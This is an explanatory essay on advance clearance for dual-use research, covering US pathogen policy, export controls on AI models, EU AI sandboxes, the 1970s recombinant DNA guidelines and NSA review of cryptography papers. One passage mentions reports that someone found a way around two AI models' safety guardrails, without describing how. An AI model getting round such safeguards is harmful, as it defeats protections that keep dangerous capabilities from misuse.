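# Asking regulators first: advance clearance for dual-use experiments, from gene splicing to AI

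## What it means to ask a regulator first

Advance clearance is an official answer to a researcher who asks, before an experiment, publication or release, whether it may go ahead. The issue comes up mostly in dual-use research, which is work whose results can be used for protective or peaceful purposes and also for harmful ones. A study of how a virus spreads between mammals helps people who make vaccines, but it could also help someone planning an attack. Owners of weak computer systems can learn from a new code-breaking method that they are vulnerable, and attackers can use the same method to get in. Governments have written rules for some of this work. Much of the rest falls, or may fall, under laws written for other purposes. Since the 1970s, scientists in several fields have had to choose between asking an official whether they may proceed and deciding for themselves.

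Suppose a virologist at an American university has trained an AI model to propose altered versions of a virus's surface protein. The work so far has been entirely on a computer, but next year the virologist would like to make a few of the variants in the laboratory with a doctoral student from abroad. The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) does not cover purely computational work, even when its purpose is to design new biological agents, unless a country, institution or person "of concern" takes part. It does cover a plan to make what the computer designed if the result could be dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that make an agent more harmful, more transmissible or harder to treat. The test is whether experts would expect that outcome with "a non-trivial likelihood"; an outcome they think possible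 but highly unlikely does not count. The virologist's variants are a borderline case. The student's involvement raises a separate question, because export rules that long predate such models can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export.

The virologist has four options. The first is to ask for clearance, which means writing a risk-benefit analysis with a university committee, sending it to the funding agency and, if the agency is interested, waiting for an independent review body that aims to answer within 90 days. The second is to decide that the work is not covered, sign a statement saying so, and start. A researcher who fails to recognise and report covered work can lose federal money for up to five years. Boston University relied on its own reading in 2022, when its officials said a disputed coronavirus study fell outside the rules at the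 time because it was not federally funded, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Questions grow over rules governing risky pathogen research*. The third is to move the work to a company or foreign laboratory that takes no American federal money, since the government only "strongly" encourages such places to follow the policy. The fourth is to drop the laboratory half and publish the computer designs.

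### The forms an official answer can take

"Ask the regulator" covers a range of procedures that differ in how much protection they give the person who asks.

| Form | Who decides | Does the answer bind? | What silence means |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Licence**: a permission without which the act is illegal | The agency that the statute names | Yes, within its terms | The act stays illegal |
| **Jurisdiction ruling**: an answer on whether a rule covers an item at all | The agency that runs the rule, often after consulting others | Yes, though the applicant can ask for reconsideration | The doubt remains |
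| **Voluntary prepublication review**: an author sends a paper to an agency before publishing | The author, with the agency's advice | No | The author may publish |
| **Notification**: the researcher tells an agency about the work | Nobody, unless the agency steps in | There is no answer to bind | The work continues, if the rule lets it start |
| **Default approval**: work may proceed if the regulator has not objected by a deadline | The regulator, by objecting | An objection does | Permission |
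| **No-action letter**: a regulator's staff write that they would not recommend enforcement | The staff, rather than the heads of the agency | Weakly; staff can change their minds | No protection |
| **Safe harbour**: a promise not to punish conduct within stated limits | Whoever makes the promise, in advance | Yes, on whoever made it | Nothing; nobody has to ask |
| **Supervised trial scheme ("sandbox")**: a test for a limited time under an agreed plan | The authority that runs the scheme | Yes, while the participant keeps to the plan | No place in the scheme; ordinary law applies |

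A jurisdiction ruling identifies the agency whose licensing rules apply, but it is easy to mistake for permission. The best-known kind is the "commodity jurisdiction" determination under American arms export rules, which the mathematician Daniel Bernstein requested for an encryption program in 1992. According to eCFR's *Commodity jurisdiction*, part of the online edition of federal regulations, the procedure is for cases where "doubt exists" about whether the US Munitions List, the government's catalogue of military items, covers something. The State Department decides after consulting the Defense and Commerce departments. The ruling only names the agency, as the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security explains in BIS's *What is a Commodity Jurisdiction request*, so the recipient may then have to apply for a licence.

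Clearance rules differ in what happens when the regulator is slow. eCFR's *Commodity jurisdiction determination requests* requires the State Department to give the applicant a preliminary response within 10 working days, but if 45 days pass without a final ruling, all the applicant gains is the right to ask for faster handling. By contrast, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *General requirements for use of an investigational new drug* (2011), a company may begin testing a new drug on people 30 days after the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) receives its application, unless the agency orders a hold. eCFR's *Investigational New Drug Application* makes an exception for emergency studies on patients who cannot consent, which need written authorisation first. The 90 days in the pathogen policy are a target that applies "to the extent practicable", so a researcher who has heard nothing by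 day 91 still has no permission. Default approval spares researchers months of delay when a regulator is slow, but it may expose the public to an experiment that nobody has reviewed properly.

A company unsure whether a plan breaks American securities law can ask the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) for a no-action letter. According to SEC's *No Action Letters*, the relief depends on the facts in the request, and staff may change their position later. SEC (1980) added that the letters give only the staff's position, not the Commission's own views. Yet a single division was then writing more than a thousand of them a year. Companies evidently found these informal, revocable replies worth requesting, which is some evidence that they will make a habit of asking a regulator first even without full legal immunity. A quick reply and a clear place to send the request may matter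 more to them.

The European Union built its scheme for AI on sandboxes, which companies enter voluntarily. Under the EU AI Act's *AI regulatory sandboxes* article, participants who keep to the plan and follow the authority's guidance in good faith face no administrative fines, though they remain liable for damage to third parties. But a 2025 paper from FARI, a Brussels AI institute, notes that the Act's duties and fines begin only once a system is on the market, so relief from them does little for someone still experimenting. Marcelin (2026) reports in *AI regulatory sandboxes* that when the legal scholar Deirdre Ahern counted in August 2025, only Spain, of the 27 member states, had a sandbox running. The deadline for the others has since slipped by a year to August 2027, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*.

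### Three moments of contact

People who argue about asking first are often thinking of different moments. Before the experiment, the reviewer can still ask for a weaker strain, a different design or no experiment at all. The American pathogen policy requires the researcher's plan to list the changes that keep the work from becoming dangerous.

Once a result exists but has not been published or released, the laboratory risk has passed and only the information can still be controlled. In the bird flu dispute of 2011 and 2012, government advisers first recommended that two journals publish with some details redacted. When that proved unworkable, the only options were to publish in full or not at all, as Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024) recounts. A company with a finished but unreleased AI model is in much the same position, and so are the two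 AI companies that the US National Security Agency reportedly asked in late 2026 to pause their codebreaking research.

The third moment comes after outsiders have found the problem. By then the regulator usually makes contact, and in a hurry. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent the AI company Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that a specific export now needs a licence. The letter covered two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), reports suggest that the department acted because someone had found a way around the models' safety guardrails. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), and the models stayed offline for 18 days.

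Some experiments turn out to need review only after they have begun. In that case, the pathogen policy requires the researcher to stop immediately and notify the funding agency within 24 hours. Evidence about review at one stage is a poor guide to review at another. A journal's success in trimming a finished paper is little evidence that a reviewer could have improved the experiment. Submitting a completed manuscript for review also doesn't count as asking first for the people living near the laboratory, because the experiment has already been done.

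### Why AI experiments leave the law unclear

Most of the relevant rules were developed around physical objects such as weapons, vials and shipped equipment. AI research produces software, model outputs and findings, and it is often hard to say what has been transferred, or to whom.

The June letter shows the difficulty. Export law covers the "release" of technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States, which it calls a deemed export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that it is a considerable stretch to call a chatbot's reply to a foreign user a release. The user never sees the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), its architecture or its code, and Commerce has itself held that potential access to a technology does not count as release. The government's best argument is distillation, in which someone sends a model enormous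 numbers of questions and trains a rival on the answers. But the export rules already exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a patient engineer can work back from it to the source code. If that possibility does not make object code a release, it is hard to see why distillation should make a chatbot's reply one.

The essay also discusses a theory raised by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, that an individual reply might be controlled technology if it contains information necessary to develop a controlled item. This theory avoids the puzzle about release, since the user plainly receives the reply. But it makes asking first nearly impossible, because nobody can request a ruling on a reply the model has not yet written. Commerce withdrew the letter on 30 June without confirming or refuting any of these theories.

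Weights are closer to an object, since someone can copy them onto a disk. A US framework of January 2025 would have put the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control for the first time. The government rescinded it that May, before its main obligations took effect, and did not replace it, though the statute behind it still stands, as *Sovereign by necessity* explains. According to *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026), it is also unsettled whether weights are speech, which would limit any licensing of their publication.

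Findings are the hardest to fit into a system of advance clearance. The direct way to learn whether an AI model helps people make a biological weapon is an uplift study, which compares people who have the model with people who have only the internet. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that researchers who run or publish such a study risk accidentally breaking national security laws or weapons treaties. The position paper *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* (2025) argues that the Act fits research practice so badly that uncertainty may keep people, especially company researchers, from publishing models and data. It proposes revising the law or issuing an authoritative interpretation, which would give everyone the same answer and spare researchers from asking case by case.

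A researcher willing to ask may not know whom to ask. BIS lists five other federal offices that may require a licence or approval when its own rules do not apply, including the State Department and the Patent and Trademark Office. Biology has no overarching law either. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) reports that only one programme, which covers certain listed agents and toxins, carries enforceable legal penalties.

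A list of named pathogens is easy to read, but it misses anything new, such as an organism designed by an AI model. The 2026 pathogen policy therefore replaced the earlier list-based approach with one based on risk, which covers new organisms but leaves many more researchers unsure whether it applies to their work. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, said that the possible readings of the policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive", in a news report that SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* summarises.

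### Four kinds of chilling effect

A chilling effect occurs when people drop, delay, move or hide lawful work because they fear the law or its uncertainty. These four responses are better counted separately, because each has a different effect on the risk that the rule was meant to reduce. Critics of regulation tend to treat them as one quantity.

When researchers drop a line of work, its benefits are lost along with its dangers. In 2023 more than 100 researchers said they had stopped studying the social network X for fear that its owner, Elon Musk, might sue them, according to a news report cited in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), a proposal to protect outsiders who test AI models. They feared a company rather than a regulator, but the calculation is the same. Often researchers drop only the informative part of the work. Many who would like to run uplift studies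 use harmless stand-ins, such as culturing low-risk bacteria, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the resulting gap in evidence as one reason nobody knows how large the danger is.

Delay is easier to document. When the previous American policy on risky pathogens came out in 2024, the influenza virologist Anice Lowen called its wider scope reasonable but told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) that more reviews would slow more research down. The 2026 policy temporarily goes further by suspending federally funded work that might count as dangerous gain-of-function research. Researchers cannot get approval for those projects until agencies have issued their guidance, due by mid-January 2027, and the new review system is in place.

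When work moves to a different overseer, it is just as risky but usually less strictly supervised. Marcelin warns that AI companies may choose the country with the least strict regulatory sandbox. In American biology, the obvious way to avoid oversight is to use private money, but the government has partly prevented this by requiring universities that receive federal life-science funds to report risky work paid for by others.

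Hidden work is the worst outcome for safety, because the experiment goes ahead and nobody outside can check it or learn from it. It can be legal, as when a company keeps a result in-house rather than find out how an agency would respond. There is also the least evidence about it, because outsiders don't see it.

### What the record leaves out

That last difficulty affects every case that follows. Suppose a hundred researchers read a vague rule, decide that it does not cover them and publish. If only one ends up in court, only that case will be recorded, and acting on one's own reading of a rule will seem to lead to court. Uneventful approvals also go unrecorded, because a scientist who asked, got a yes in two weeks and carried on has no story to tell a journalist. Known cases therefore over-represent disputes, both among researchers who asked and among those who did not.

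Official files fill only part of the gap. The SEC publishes no-action requests along with its replies, but under the rules in eCFR, an applicant whose request for confidential treatment is about to be denied may withdraw the letter, which then never becomes public. Is-informed letters are secret by default, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, and the public learned of the one to Anthropic because the company announced it. Under the pathogen policy, the review body may randomly audit up to 25% of each year's statements that a project is not covered. Publishing the error rate would provide a rare figure for how often researchers misread a rule in their own favour. The policy requires the body to publish its recommendations but has no such requirement for audit results.

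Without such figures, we cannot estimate from a collection of cases how often asking goes wrong, or how often not asking does. Cases can show how a rule was applied to a particular request, including how long the answer took, what it changed in the experiment, and what the researcher did next. They are most useful when two people faced the same rule at about the same time and only one asked.

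## Gene splicing, 1974 to 1982: scientists set up their own duty to ask

Recombinant DNA research, or gene splicing, means joining a piece of DNA from one organism to the DNA of another, usually inside a bacterium that copies the foreign piece every time it divides. Biologists first reported doing it in 1972. No law covered the technique, so a researcher who wanted official clearance had nobody to ask. Within four years, researchers had arranged for an office to answer requests for clearance and for rules about when they had to wait for its answer.

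In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student of the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg, described at a summer course a plan to splice a monkey virus into a bacterial virus and put the result into bacteria. Robert Pollack, a colleague who heard about the plan there, gave the first warning. He feared that the bacteria might copy and spread harmful genes, and telephoned Berg to talk him out of the experiment. Berg dropped it, according to Cook-Deegan's *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a history written for the US bioethics commission.

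By 1974 Berg was chairing a committee on the subject for the National Academy of Sciences. That July its members published a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments. According to Time's *Doomsday*, these involved animal tumour viruses or would make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. Berg later said, in the DNA Learning Center's *The moratorium letter regarding risky experiments, Paul Berg*, that people wrongly remember the letter as a call to stop everything. Many scientists protested, and nobody could punish a researcher who ignored the request. Yet everyone observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. It must have helped that the pause lasted only about seven months and did not affect most of biology.

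The pause ended with a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. Berg's committee invited about 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, and the conference recommended going ahead with most experiments under suitable containment. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, had recently set up the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC), which met the day after the conference and adopted its statement as interim rules. When the RAC finished its own guidelines that December, the NIH director, Donald Fredrickson, insisted on a public hearing, to the dismay of the committee's chairman. Fredrickson issued the guidelines in June 1976.

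### Who had to ask, and about what

The guidelines prohibited some experiments and graded the rest on two scales, physical and biological containment, which Talbot explains in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*. Physical containment ran from P1, an ordinary hospital microbiology laboratory, to P4, where scientists worked through glove ports in airtight cabinets. Biological containment depended on the microbe. The lowest level allowed K-12, a harmless laboratory strain of the bacterium *E. coli*, and the higher levels required versions so weakened that they would probably die outside the laboratory. Researchers looked up a planned experiment to find the level it needed on each scale.

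The guidelines already covered many experiments, but a researcher could not use a new plasmid, a small loop of DNA that carries the foreign piece into the bacterium, until NIH had certified it. Changes to a project already under way also needed NIH's prior approval, which annoyed people a good deal. Universities had their own biosafety committees, but these had little say at first because the scientists did not want local colleagues second-guessing their protocols. Fredrickson, in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, blamed that preference for some of the delays that followed. The British, writing rules at about the same time, set minimum standards and let the rest develop case by case.

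NIH (1976) announced that the guidelines bound its own laboratories, its grant holders and its contractors. Other federal agencies soon applied them to the research they funded, but private companies were free to ignore them. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on gene splicing in 1977, several of which would have covered private companies, but none reached the floor of either house. Most companies followed the guidelines anyway. In 1980 NIH gave them a formal way to register experiments and get plasmids certified, and by 1983, Talbot reports, 51 firms had registered their safety committees. Some also asked permission to grow more than 10 litres of altered bacteria, the threshold for prior approval, to make insulin, growth hormone and interferon. Firms that planned to sell insulin presumably wanted a federal approval on file.

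### The plasmid that NIH had approved but not certified

In early 1977 several teams were racing to clone the insulin gene. A group at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), wanted to use a new plasmid, pBR322, built in Herbert Boyer's laboratory there. Boyer had written to NIH in December 1976 to ask for approval. The RAC approved the plasmid provisionally in mid-January but wanted more safety data before the NIH director certified it. Boyer phoned the news to his laboratory, and someone there phoned Axel Ullrich, a German researcher who had been in the country for six months. Somewhere in these calls the condition was left out, and Ullrich started cloning.

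On 4 February Ullrich learned at a laboratory meeting that the certification had not come through. According to the university's biosafety committee, the team made no new clones after that but went on growing and examining the ones it had. On 1 March an NIH official told Howard Goodman, who ran the laboratory, that nobody could use pBR322 yet. The next day Ullrich confirmed that he had the rat insulin gene, the first mammalian gene anyone had cloned. William Rutter, the department's chairman, then telephoned NIH's deputy director, and the two agreed that Ullrich should destroy the clones and that the university would make no formal report. Ullrich destroyed them on 19 March.

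NIH certified a different plasmid, pMB9, on 18 April. Three weeks later the team submitted a paper that credited the insulin result to pMB9, and in May Rutter and Goodman announced the result at a press conference without mentioning the earlier work. The reporter Nicholas Wade made the story public in *Science* on 30 September. A Senate subcommittee questioned Rutter in November. The university and NIH both investigated and took no further action.

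The University of California later sued the drug company Eli Lilly over its insulin patents, and in 1995 the trial judge, whose findings Cook-Deegan reprints, concluded that the published data had come from the forbidden plasmid after all. Ullrich had destroyed the bacteria, but the researchers had kept the purified DNA. Three of the gene fragments in the paper began and ended at exactly the same points as clones in his pBR322 notebook. Goodman's notes of a call to the biotechnology company Genentech on 15 March 1977 included the words "Lay low. Not approved. Can't apply for patent yet." The judge also found that Rutter had not been candid with the senators. The university disputed the finding about the plasmid. In *The Regents of the University of California v. Eli Lilly and Company* (1997), the Federal Circuit ruled that the choice of plasmid did not affect whether the invention deserved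 a patent, and so overturned the finding of misconduct towards the patent office. But the appeal judges also wrote that pBR322 "appears to have been used".

The rule looks poor in hindsight. The missing safety data arrived in May and showed that pBR322, in weakened bacteria, was as safe as anything then available. NIH certified it on 7 July, nearly six months after the RAC's provisional approval. Meanwhile, researchers who followed the rule had to use a plasmid that Cook-Deegan calls technically inferior and less safe. The RAC met four times a year, and the office that ran the guidelines admitted it was "desperately understaffed". The delays were bound to frustrate scientists who counted their lead over rivals in days.

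Slow review explains why the researchers were tempted to break the rules, and a garbled phone message excuses the first few weeks, but neither explains why nobody told NIH in writing once the laboratory knew of the breach. Keeping quiet did have advantages. The trial judge thought it impossible to say whether the university would still have been first to file for a patent if its researchers had followed the rules. Cook-Deegan adds that news of the breach in the spring of 1977, while Congress was still considering its bills, might have led to a stricter law for the whole field.

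The team that broke the guidelines lost no money, but Charles Thomas of Harvard, who called the dangers of gene splicing "imaginary", had his gene-splicing grants frozen for five months during an investigation. Environmental campaigners had discovered that NIH had no formal agreement on file for his experiments. Investigators eventually found that his laboratory had followed the guidelines throughout and that the missing paperwork was partly the fault of Harvard and NIH.

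### Martin Cline goes abroad

Martin Cline, a blood specialist at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), applied in May 1979 to treat patients with inherited blood disorders by inserting healthy genes into their marrow cells. The application went to two committees, one for research on people and one for gene splicing, and each waited for the other. Cline then offered to cut the DNA into fragments before using it, so that it would no longer count as recombinant or need the gene-splicing committee's review. Cook-Deegan judges that this made the treatment arguably more dangerous and less likely to work. The human-research committee sent the plan to four outside experts, after letting Cline strike out direct competitors. All four called it premature.

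Cline did not wait for the decision. On 10 and 11 July 1980 he treated a 21-year-old woman in Israel, and on 15 and 16 July a 16-year-old girl in Naples. UCLA's committee rejected his application the next day. He had used recombinant DNA, after telling the Israeli hospital and both patients that he would not. An NIH ethicist heard rumours and telephoned Cline, who denied everything. The *Los Angeles Times* published the story in October, and The Harvard Crimson's *UCLA to Investigate Geneticist* (1980) reported that UCLA had asked him to step down temporarily as head of his division.

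Cline had to give up his department chairmanship. NIH ended several of his grants early, and for three years he had to attach its report on the case to any new application for NIH money or to do gene-splicing work or research on people. The rules had still applied to him abroad, because the guidelines covered any molecule made with federal research money and the rules on human subjects covered him as a UCLA employee. Both patients lived for more than a decade, thanks to a different treatment.

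Cline had good reason to expect a refusal and acted before it came. The committees did handle his application badly over fourteen months of review, but he was hardly uncertain about the law, and having applied left him less able to plead ignorance than a researcher who had never asked. In response to the failure, the RAC set up a group in 1984 to examine gene therapy proposals nationally, so that a university committee would no longer have to judge its own star researcher alone. By the end of 1996 the group had considered 149 proposals.

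### Relaxing the rules

Within six months of the guidelines' release, Fredrickson thought they needed revising. The molecular biologists who wrote them had not consulted enough specialists in infection, who could have told them how unlikely K-12 was to turn into an epidemic germ. Experts meeting at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977 agreed that inserting foreign DNA could not turn K-12 into one. But NIH had provided no procedure for changing the guidelines, and the new version took effect only in January 1979, after two rounds of proposals, two public hearings and a legal review.

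That version lowered containment levels, exempted the least worrying experiments and let anyone propose a change, which the RAC would debate in public. Revisions then came about every three months. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) reports that from January 1980 many researchers working with K-12 had to notify only their local committee, and that in July 1981 NIH exempted K-12 work entirely, along with work in a few other hosts. About 80% of all gene-splicing studies used K-12, so most of the field went from federal control to none in five years. The University of Oregon's *Guide to the NIH Guidelines* (2026) still includes the exemption, except for DNA from the more dangerous pathogens.

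In April 1981 David Baltimore, who had sat on Berg's committee in 1974, and a colleague proposed making what remained of the guidelines voluntary and dropping all penalties. The RAC published a version of this plan. Susan Gottesman, who chaired its working group on revision, then proposed an alternative that kept the rules compulsory for institutions with NIH money and kept prior review for some experiments. The RAC backed her alternative by 17 votes to 3 in February 1982.

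### Did it work?

Cook-Deegan counts only two real breaches of the guidelines, one of them deliberate, and calls the system a remarkable success. Two is a minimum, since quieter cases may never have come out. NIH's own guidelines office learned of the UCSF breach from a journalist's phone call. Still, researchers followed the rules even though many of them thought the rules excessive, and companies complied without being required to. Talbot, writing in 1983, noted that ten years of experiments and millions of clones had produced no demonstrated hazard. We can't credit the guidelines for this, since the same evidence suggests that the hazard was never large. The better argument for them is that they allowed research to continue while people learned how large the hazard was, and that they were relaxed after 1978 as evidence accumulated.

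Critics could fairly call the arrangement self-interested. Molecular biologists dominated Asilomar, and the RAC began with 14 members, all scientists. Fredrickson openly counted protecting scientists' opportunity to continue experiments among the reasons for issuing guidelines quickly, and scientific societies lobbied hard against the bills in Congress. But the experts' narrow backgrounds mostly hurt the experts themselves, by making the first rules stricter than necessary. A review by laypeople also provides a rough check on their judgement. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the higher-risk work at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and appointed a review board that included a nurse, a social worker and the owner of a heating oil business. None of them knew anything about the subject. After hearing more than 75 hours of testimony, the board recommended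 letting the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines, with a few additions.

The objection that the guidelines covered too little is harder to answer, since they dealt with accidents. In June 1980, a month before Cline's trips, the leaders of the main Protestant, Catholic and Jewish bodies complained to President Carter that no agency was addressing the ethics of genetic engineering in any major way. The RAC's later work on gene therapy partly addressed this complaint. The committee paid less attention to deliberate misuse. In June 1982 it decided against adding a ban on using gene splicing to develop biological weapons, reasoning that the 1972 treaty against such weapons already covered it. This was legally sound, but a treaty between governments gives a biologist no one to ask about an experiment that others might misuse. Later rules on virus research tried to fill that gap.

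## Cryptography papers and the NSA, 1975 to 1989: voluntary review before publication

Unlike gene splicers, who had to create an office that could answer their questions, cryptographers in the same years already faced an agency with strong views about their work. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects the American government's own, had no legal power over most of what they published and would not tell them which parts worried it. According to Boak's *A History of U.S. Communications Security* (1981), a set of lectures for new NSA staff that the agency later declassified, the NSA had close to a monopoly on serious cryptography in the United States from the early 1950s until about 1970.

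Older codes work only if sender and receiver already share a secret key, which somebody has to deliver. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University proposed public-key cryptography, in which each person publishes one key for encrypting messages and keeps a different one secret for decrypting them. A few months later Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) found a practical version, the RSA system. The recipient multiplies two large prime numbers and publishes the product, along with an exponent. With the small primes 3 and 11, the product is 33, and the exponent could be 3. To send the number 4, someone computes 4³ = 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. The recipient raises 31 to a secret exponent, 7, and divides by 33, which leaves a remainder of 4. Anyone who knows that 33 is 3 × 11 can work out the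 secret exponent, but with primes of fifty digits, nobody knew a practical way to recover them from the product.

The NSA feared that foreign governments would adopt codes it could not break, or would learn from American papers that their codes were weak and replace them. It also feared that someone would publish a method for breaking American codes, though it thought this less likely.

Hellman had first asked the NSA which areas of research to avoid, because he did not want to encroach on its work. Its staff would not tell him, according to Stanford Magazine's *Keeping Secrets* (2014). Such a list would presumably have been useful to foreign intelligence services too.

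### The letter to the engineers

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, a member of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), wrote to the society, which had published Hellman's papers, giving only a home address. He argued that the State Department's arms export rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, covered technical articles on encryption. According to the summary in Pierce (1984), *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*, Meyer warned that participants in the cryptography sessions at the society's symposium at Cornell University that October risked severe criminal penalties unless the society obtained licences first. Two reporters from *Science* discovered that Meyer worked for the NSA. A Senate committee later concluded that he had written on his own initiative.

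Hellman took the letter to John Schwartz, Stanford's lawyer, who replied three days before the symposium that publishing would not in itself break the law. The Atomic Energy Act and the executive order on classified information did not seem to cover unclassified cryptography research. Schwartz could not rule out a prosecution under the arms export law, though it might well fail under the First Amendment. He told Hellman that Stanford would defend him in court but could not pay a fine or serve a jail sentence for him.

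Hellman was due to appear with two graduate students, Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig. Schwartz advised against letting the students speak. They were not Stanford employees, so the university might struggle to justify paying their legal bills, and a long court case would hurt a new PhD more than a tenured professor. Both still wanted to speak, but after talking to their families they agreed to stand silently on the stage on 10 October while Hellman presented their work. Landau recounts in *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency* that Rivest, at MIT, had stopped mailing out copies of the RSA paper on the advice of the university's lawyers, and then resumed. About 7,000 people asked for a copy.

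The government prosecuted nobody, so the letter's measurable effect was that some preprints went out late and two students stayed silent. A researcher without a university lawyer might have dropped the talk, though. The researchers had asked people on their side for advice and got it within days.

Schwartz's reading soon had official support. On 11 May 1978 the Justice Department advised the President's science adviser that the arms rules were unconstitutional insofar as they restrained private scientists from disclosing cryptographic ideas. The department's lawyers added that a duty to submit papers for review might be lawful if it came with precise guidelines and procedural safeguards. The opinion did not bind the NSA, whose director, Admiral Bobby Inman, disagreed with it. It became public only when a House subcommittee released it in February 1980, according to the House Committee on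 Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980). For nearly two years, researchers could not see the government's fairly clear answer to the question they most wanted to ask. The State Department also issued a public clarification of the rules that February, but the committee thought it clarified little.

### Secrecy orders on patent applications

A cryptographer who applied for a patent was in effect asking for clearance. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office showed sensitive applications to the defence agencies. If the head of an agency thought disclosure would be "detrimental to the national security", the office had to order the inventor to keep the invention secret. Disobeying could bring a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. In the 1979 fiscal year the office received 107,409 applications, showed 4,829 to the agencies and issued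 243 secrecy orders. Inventors could appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, but only three appeals had reached the Secretary since 1958, and each time the office lifted the order before the Secretary ruled. No court had ever reviewed whether an order was justified.

Of the 243 applications, 200 already carried classification markings when they arrived, mostly because they came from the government or its contractors. The other 43 came from people who may not have known that their work was sensitive. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, was in that position in 1978. He had invented a cipher device, and the university's patent foundation applied for a patent in October 1977. The secrecy order arrived the following April. It gave no reason, no end date and no method of appeal.

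Davida first heard of the order by telephone, within earshot of several students waiting in his office. He had already described some of the work in a grant proposal, and the departmental secretary may have sent his technical report to anyone who requested it. The order required him to name the people who had received the report, which would have involved his colleagues. His chancellor, Werner Baum, wrote to the National Science Foundation (NSF), the government's main funder of basic research outside medicine, and newspapers reported the story. In June the Patent Office withdrew the order in a one-paragraph notice.

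At about the same time as Davida's secrecy order, the NSA obtained another on a cheap voice scrambler for telephones and radios that Carl Nicolai and two partners in Seattle had invented. Nicolai accused the agency of trying to limit Americans' privacy, and the patent office lifted that order in October 1978.

Inman blamed middle managers for the Davida secrecy order, which covered material that had already appeared in print. He had asked for the Nicolai order himself because his reviewers disagreed about the danger and he thought the agency should err on the side of national security when in doubt. He later required a board of senior staff to agree before the NSA sought an order. The House committee welcomed the change but refused to excuse the Davida order as a well-meaning blunder.

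Inman also said that if Davida had published in an academic journal, there would have been no question of a secrecy order. He meant this as a defence, but it shows that the law treated inventors badly for coming to the government, since the Act could be used to silence those who filed a patent application but not those who published without telling anyone.

### Grant proposals as an early checkpoint

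The NSA had a better chance of influencing research before it happened, because federal grants paid for most of the serious academic work. In April 1977 two of its officials, including the David Boak who gave the lectures, visited the NSF and suggested that a presidential directive gave the agency control over all cryptographic work. The NSF's staff replied that they had checked nearly two years earlier and found that no such directive covered research. One of the visitors said that they "would have to get a law passed". The NSF did agree to let NSA experts comment on the technical quality of proposals. It did not agree to consider the proposals' security implications, but three weeks later Boak's colleague wrote as though it had.

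Reading proposals proved a poor way to spot danger. The NSA had reviewed and approved the NSF grant that Rivest used to develop RSA. According to an internal history quoted in Stanford Magazine, the proposal's wording "was so general that the Agency did not spot the threat".

The NSA was more alert by the summer of 1980, when Inman wrote to the NSF about new proposals from Adleman and Rivest. He warned that open publication of the probable results would seriously harm national security, according to *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982), a history written for the National Academies. On 14 August an NSF official phoned Adleman to say that the foundation would not pay for parts of his project, and would explain only that this was an "interagency matter". The next day Inman phoned to offer NSA money instead. Adleman did not want it because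 he feared that the agency would classify his work and cut off his funds if he objected. Inman gave *Science* a friendlier explanation, that the proposals had looked like good ones for starting an NSA grants programme. Both motives may have been real, but Adleman had no way to tell which mattered more.

In November 1980, the NSF's acting director, Donald Langenberg, announced that the agency would continue supporting cryptography while coordinating with the NSA. Adleman received his grant in December, just under four months after the telephone call, on the new condition that he tell the NSF about any results that might need classifying and delay publication for up to 60 days while officials decided.

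MIT rejected that wording for Rivest's grant. It thought the clause unnecessary because it already sent its cryptography results to the NSA when it sent them to other specialists for comment. The two sides negotiated milder language, and Rivest got the grant in September 1981. The wait may have done him little harm, because he had mistakenly applied a year early.

### The Public Cryptography Study Group

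Inman's staff had given him a choice between doing nothing, seeking new legislation and persuading researchers to cooperate. He tried legislation first, hoping for something like the Atomic Energy Act, which makes even private work on nuclear weapons secret from the moment someone does it. The proposal failed because neither Congress nor the Carter administration wanted to extend the Pentagon's controls. He then turned to persuasion, and in 1978 he gave the first press interview by any NSA director and called for a dialogue with academics.

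The American Council on Education, which represents universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group with NSF money. The group first met in March 1980. Its nine members included mathematicians and computer scientists nominated by their professional societies, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. Baum, the former Milwaukee chancellor, chaired it, and Davida represented the IEEE's Computer Society.

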